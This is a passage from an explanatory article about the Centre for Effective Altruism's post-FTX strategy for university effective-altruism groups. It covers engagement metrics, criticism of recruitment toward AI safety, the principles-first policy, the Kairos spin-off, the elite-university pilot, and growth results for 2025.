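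Another organiser asked whether people who needed a part-time salary in the meantime should try the EA Infrastructure Fund. Pijpers had not yet managed to coordinate with the fund, and encouraged such people to apply to Open Philanthropy before the 31 December deadline.

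## What strategy and measures of success did CEA adopt afterwards?

CEA had spent about two years looking for a better way to measure whether a student group was doing any good by the time Open Philanthropy handed EA groups over to it. Its first measure was the number of highly engaged EAs (HEAs) in a group, meaning people who take EA ideas seriously enough to let them shape major choices. Rothman and Gledhill were already writing about HEAs in early 2022, before FTX failed.

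CEA didn't trust the count of highly engaged EAs (HEAs). For its review of UGAP's autumn 2022 round, organisers at 27 groups reported a total of 104–119 HEAs, and said that 55–66 of these had become highly engaged that semester. CEA thought organisers tended to overestimate. It guessed, very roughly, that 15–25 people had become highly engaged who wouldn't have done so without a group, or fewer than one per group. It also disliked the definition of an HEA, because it doesn't specify which actions count and organisers interpreted it very differently. CEA kept using the count because it had nothing better and wanted to make some comparisons.

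CEA's other regular measure was satisfaction. In the same review, 58 of the 112 organisers rated how likely they were to recommend UGAP, and the average was 9.04 out of 10. Ratings like this are useful for improving a mentoring scheme, but they don't measure whether an organiser's group changes anyone's plans.

In September 2023, CEA said it was collecting data on actions such as taking the Giving What We Can pledge, getting careers advice from 80,000 Hours, or working for an EA organisation. It thought the pledges and advice calls alone justified its programmes' cost, though it was hard to know how many would have happened anyway. It gave no figures, so outsiders couldn't check this. Over the following year, the team put the equivalent of 0.3 of a full-time post into evaluation. CEA said this had given it a much better understanding of the scale of OSP's impact, but again gave no estimate.

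At the start of 2025, CEA built a model to count people at successive levels of engagement across all its programmes. A student who attends a group's introductory event counts as exploring EA. Finishing an introductory fellowship moves the student up a level, and becoming highly engaged moves them up another. The top level is for people already making significant contributions, whom CEA identifies mainly by their jobs. Anyone at one level also counts towards the levels below it. CEA therefore kept the HEA count, which it had doubted in 2023, as its measure of a group's most committed members.

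### Criticism of how groups recruit

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (August 2023), Dave Banerjee, a former president of Columbia's group, explained why he was leaving EA. He argued that groups steer newcomers towards AI safety without teaching them to judge the case for it. The introductory fellowship begins with global health and animal welfare, then turns to AI and threats to humanity's survival. Students who like only the early weeks may conclude that EA has no place for them. Those who stay become the next organisers, so the group's range of opinion narrows.

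Banerjee gave an example from his own teaching. He asked five students in the last week of a fellowship which problem was most pressing. Two said global health, two said AI safety and one said climate change. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, although neither had a background in AI, and he didn't follow up with the others.

He also criticized retreats. About three months after he joined, he flew to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat, where almost everyone told him that AI safety mattered most. He had no time to read counterarguments and went home convinced. Several months later he decided he had been "duped".

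Banerjee knew Columbia well but knew other groups mainly through organisers at selective American universities. He also suspected that he was overestimating how much facilitators influence students, since people who become highly engaged often held similar views already. His examples can't show how much of the agreement comes from persuasion and how much from who chooses to stay, but either would produce a group in which few people disagree.

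MacAskill replied that the problem was partly one of measurement, because new AI safety researchers are easier for a group to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He suggested that AI safety should have a separate movement because he feared it would otherwise end up "eating EA". Another commenter, who had come to AI safety through EA principles, thought it would be wrong to push out people who had done the same and wanted more investment in EA's fundamentals.

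Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university team, said the team shared many of Banerjee's worries. When it interviewed organisers, it raised counterarguments to see whether they understood the ideas they supported. She defended retreats as a way to give people time to think about big decisions, but agreed that they could go badly. She apologised to Banerjee, who had attended a CEA retreat.

McCurdy had given a talk on these problems in early 2023, and she published a written version in May 2024. She described organisers who are too zealous, too open or too exclusionary. An organiser who is too zealous brushes aside a sceptic's objection and moves on to the next person, so the sceptic leaves and the group fills with people who agree easily. One who is too open spends the group's time on any cause a member feels attached to, even if other causes would do far more good. One who is too exclusionary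 dismisses a thoughtful newcomer for reaching the wrong conclusion. These mistakes are hard to notice because people who are put off rarely stay to answer a survey, and attendance can still look healthy.

Little of this was a response to FTX. In July 2022, McCurdy's *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers* had already warned against being "too salesy". *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, which Banerjee reread before he left, also argued that student groups were driving away good people by trying to engage lots of new ones.

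By 2024 McCurdy thought she had overreacted to the risks. She wrote that this had made her less enthusiastic in public about community building over the past year, which she considered a mistake. That October, CEA described overzealous organisers as a problem of the past.

### Robinson and the principles-first policy

Zachary Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy and then led Effective Ventures' American charity after FTX failed. CEA's search committee recommended him after considering hundreds of candidates and running dozens of blinded work tests, and he moved to CEA in early 2024.

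Some people worried about Robinson's independence because he came from CEA's main funder and was also a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the AI company Anthropic. One commenter thought an ordinary forum user could have predicted the choice without a long search. A member of the committee agreed that it had spent too much time on the process, since Robinson had been among its five to ten most promising candidates at the start.

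The board had been open to a different direction for CEA, but Robinson decided against breaking it up, renaming it or turning it into an AI organisation. In August 2024 he announced that CEA would remain "principles-first", promoting a way of thinking about how to do good instead of a particular cause. He named four principles:

- scope sensitivity, or caring much more about helping a thousand people than ten
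- a scout mindset, or trying to find the truth instead of defending one's own ideas
- impartiality towards those one helps, including strangers, animals and future generations
- recognition of trade-offs, because time and money are limited

Robinson's main argument was that many people ask how they can do more good, and campaigns for a single cause might never reach them. He had been one of these people. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety, but he took it seriously only after long conversations with people in EA who shared his values. He also thought that a community built on principles could adapt as the world changed, and that people working on different causes learn from each other.

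Robinson acknowledged some drawbacks to having one community cover many causes. A scandal in AI safety can damage animal advocates too, and an organisation that works on a single cause can build more expertise and better contacts. He wasn't confident that either approach was much better, and thought EA needed both.

CEA still gave some causes more attention than others under this policy. At its main conferences in 2023, 64% of the cause-specific sessions on the main stages were about existential risk, 21% were about global health and development, and 15% were about animal welfare. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, partly because most of CEA's money came from an Open Philanthropy team that focuses on catastrophic risks. The introductory syllabus also kept the order Banerjee had criticised, with the weeks on global health and animals followed by three weeks on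 longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority), AI and related ideas.

A commenter on *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* objected that the principles gave little reason to expect improvement, because they were vague and CEA had stated them for years. Robinson had also said that he didn't expect big changes here. The policy mattered to student groups mostly because it determined which groups CEA would support.

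### AI safety groups leave CEA

CEA began mentoring a few AI safety groups through OSP in 2023, in response to demand. The pilot went well, and in April 2024 CEA advertised for a second co-founder to help turn it into an independent organisation. Agustín Covarrubias, the first co-founder, announced the new organisation, Kairos, in October. Kairos accepted 35 applicants from 31 groups in its first independent round. CEA said it made the change to stay focused on principles-first EA groups, and didn't mention FTX.

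Kairos now offers organisers of AI safety groups funding and mentoring through its Pathfinder Fellowship. In 2026 it raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, or about $25 million a year. That is more than CEA spent on all its operations in 2025, though Kairos also runs a research mentoring programme and plans to start new organisations. An ambitious student interested in AI therefore has a well-funded alternative to the EA group.

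EA organisers also had to adjust when 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to focus on AI. CEA's chief of staff restated the principles-first policy, and the university team suggested other careers services, such as Probably Good, for members with different interests.

### From consolidation to growth

In March 2025 Robinson and his chief of staff, Oscar Howie, said that CEA had deliberately not tried to grow the EA community in 2024 and had concentrated on hiring, cutting costs and planning. For 2025 and 2026 they adopted a strategy of "stewardship", meaning that CEA would take more responsibility for the movement's direction instead of mainly providing infrastructure and support. They wanted to grow the community, improve EA's reputation, find more donors and strengthen CEA itself.

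Robinson and Howie explicitly linked CEA's push for growth to FTX, calling it "the first concerted effort to grow EA post-FTX" after more than two years in a "defensive crouch". They thought growth would be strong evidence that the movement was recovering. They also thought it was achievable, because many of CEA's programmes had shrunk only modestly even though CEA had cut spending and hadn't been trying to grow them.

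One commenter was surprised by how prominent growth was. He argued that if FTX had done much of the damage, CEA should put more work into governance, trust and explaining what had gone wrong. He added that many newcomers with little background could make existing members feel that the movement was drifting away from them, and that some people might see the focus on growth as a refusal to acknowledge past failures. McCurdy, who now led CEA's growth work, replied that CEA wanted moderate growth over several years, that this included keeping existing members, and that she was fighting to keep lower admission standards "off the table". The commenter concluded that they probably didn't disagree much about what to do.

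Another commenter pointed out that growth and principles can conflict, since it is harder to give people a deep understanding of EA when groups grow quickly. McCurdy thought many suitable people had never heard of EA. She cited a survey at New York University that suggested over five times as many students were sympathetic to EA as were both sympathetic to it and familiar with it.

She also told group organisers not to change their plans in response to the strategy. CEA still advised them to advertise widely at the start of a semester, then spend most of their time on the few people who took the ideas most seriously.

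### The return to leading universities

CEA had said in September 2023, before Robinson arrived, that it was likely to expand its support for highly ranked universities. It began a pilot in summer 2024 with 15 organisers at ten of them: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. These organisers got a mentor earlier than organisers of other groups did, and those in the United States attended a planning retreat in August.

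In *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*, Pijpers, McCurdy and Dial (2024) wrote that they hoped that by June 2027 each group would produce at least eight new highly engaged people a year who took significant action, have 50 or more students finish a fellowship, and send 15–20 members to EA conferences. Each Campus Centre had also aimed for eight such people a year, but the pilot relied mainly on mentoring students instead of hiring full-time staff.

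Pijpers reported in *Joris P's quick takes* that applications for introductory fellowships averaged 32 per group in autumn 2024, up from 14 a year earlier. Two of the groups had received no applications in 2023, so part of the increase came from restarting inactive groups. CEA's figures for 2023 were also incomplete.

The choice of universities revived an old argument about elitism. Pijpers accepted that most of the talented people EA would want are not at these few universities, and wrote that he felt sad that so few people had such outsized opportunities to shape the world. But since they did, he thought EA should try to persuade some of them to use their position well. He also thought CEA could take on the pilot now that its broader support was firmly in place, and that it could pass on whatever worked to other groups.

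He estimated that the pilot had taken about 20% of the team's time since May 2024, and broad support programmes at least 30%. With ten groups in the pilot and 66 in that autumn's OSP, each pilot group got up to about four times as much staff time. This extra time is a reasonable bet if students at these universities are much more likely to reach influential positions and act on EA ideas. However, a commenter on the stewardship strategy suggested that CEA could have chosen approaches easier to scale, such as running online programmes or focusing on universities that are both good and large.

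### What happened in 2025

CEA had aimed to increase the number of people at each level of engagement by 7.5–10% in 2025. According to Robinson and Howie (2026), the increase was 20–25%. Most of these people came through its website, conferences and online programmes, but the student groups CEA supported grew too:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilot universities** | | | |
| Attended an introductory event | 205 | 638 | +211% |
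| Finished an introductory fellowship | 113 | 235 | +108% |
| Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | +133% |
| **Other supported groups** | | | |
| Attended an introductory event | about 1,000 | about 1,500 | +50% |
| Finished an introductory fellowship | about 650 | about 700 | +8% |
| Highly engaged members | about 200 | about 275 | +38% |

The percentages here are calculated from the raw counts. CEA reported much larger increases in highly engaged members, of 233% at pilot universities and 135% elsewhere, apparently because it gave the 2025 total as a percentage of the 2024 total instead of calculating the increase. It made the same mistake for fellowship graduates at pilot universities.

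CEA didn't give the number of groups behind these counts, so it isn't clear how much the typical group grew. CEA said it had revived several groups at the pilot universities, including Stanford's, and a revived group can add a lot to a total as small as 113. If the pilot still had ten groups in 2025, they averaged about 24 fellowship graduates each, roughly half of CEA's target, and about eight highly engaged members. They may still have missed the target of eight new highly engaged people per group each year, because the total of 84 may include students who were already highly engaged in 2024.

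Elsewhere, 50% more people came to introductory events, but only about 8% more finished a fellowship. The number of highly engaged members rose more, but that figure depends on the measure CEA trusted least.

CEA grew overall without spending much more. Costs for the whole organisation, not just the university programmes, rose by 0.4% to $20.5 million. This excludes an Oxford office building and EA Funds, which it took over during the year.

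A commenter on the results asked whether CEA had considered measuring career changes and donations. Rory Fenton, who had joined the previous month to build up its evaluation work, replied that this was a top priority but that he was still learning. CEA also said it puts real-world impact ahead of numerical targets, and that it had held back from promoting some programmes because they weren't ready. Its top level of engagement, which comes closest to measuring impact, grew by an estimated 20%, though CEA had to extrapolate the end of 2025 after a problem with its data supplier. This level counts people in recognisably high-impact jobs but leaves out donors, and a student who finished a fellowship in 2025 may take years to reach such a job.

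### Plans for 2026

CEA lowered its 2026 growth target to at least 10–15% at each level to prepare for a much larger expansion from 2027. It wanted most of that expansion to come from people already seriously involved. It had made less progress on EA's reputation. Robinson and Howie wrote that their work outside the EA community had not yet produced results, partly because they had struggled to hire. The communications team ended 2025 with three people instead of the planned seven.

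By autumn 2026, effective altruism faced a new kind of criticism. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) described attacks from the Trump administration and parts of Silicon Valley, mostly over EA's support for AI regulation. Robinson said the movement was "on an up right now", citing attendance at October's EA Global conference in New York. He also said it would be false to equate EA with AI safety.
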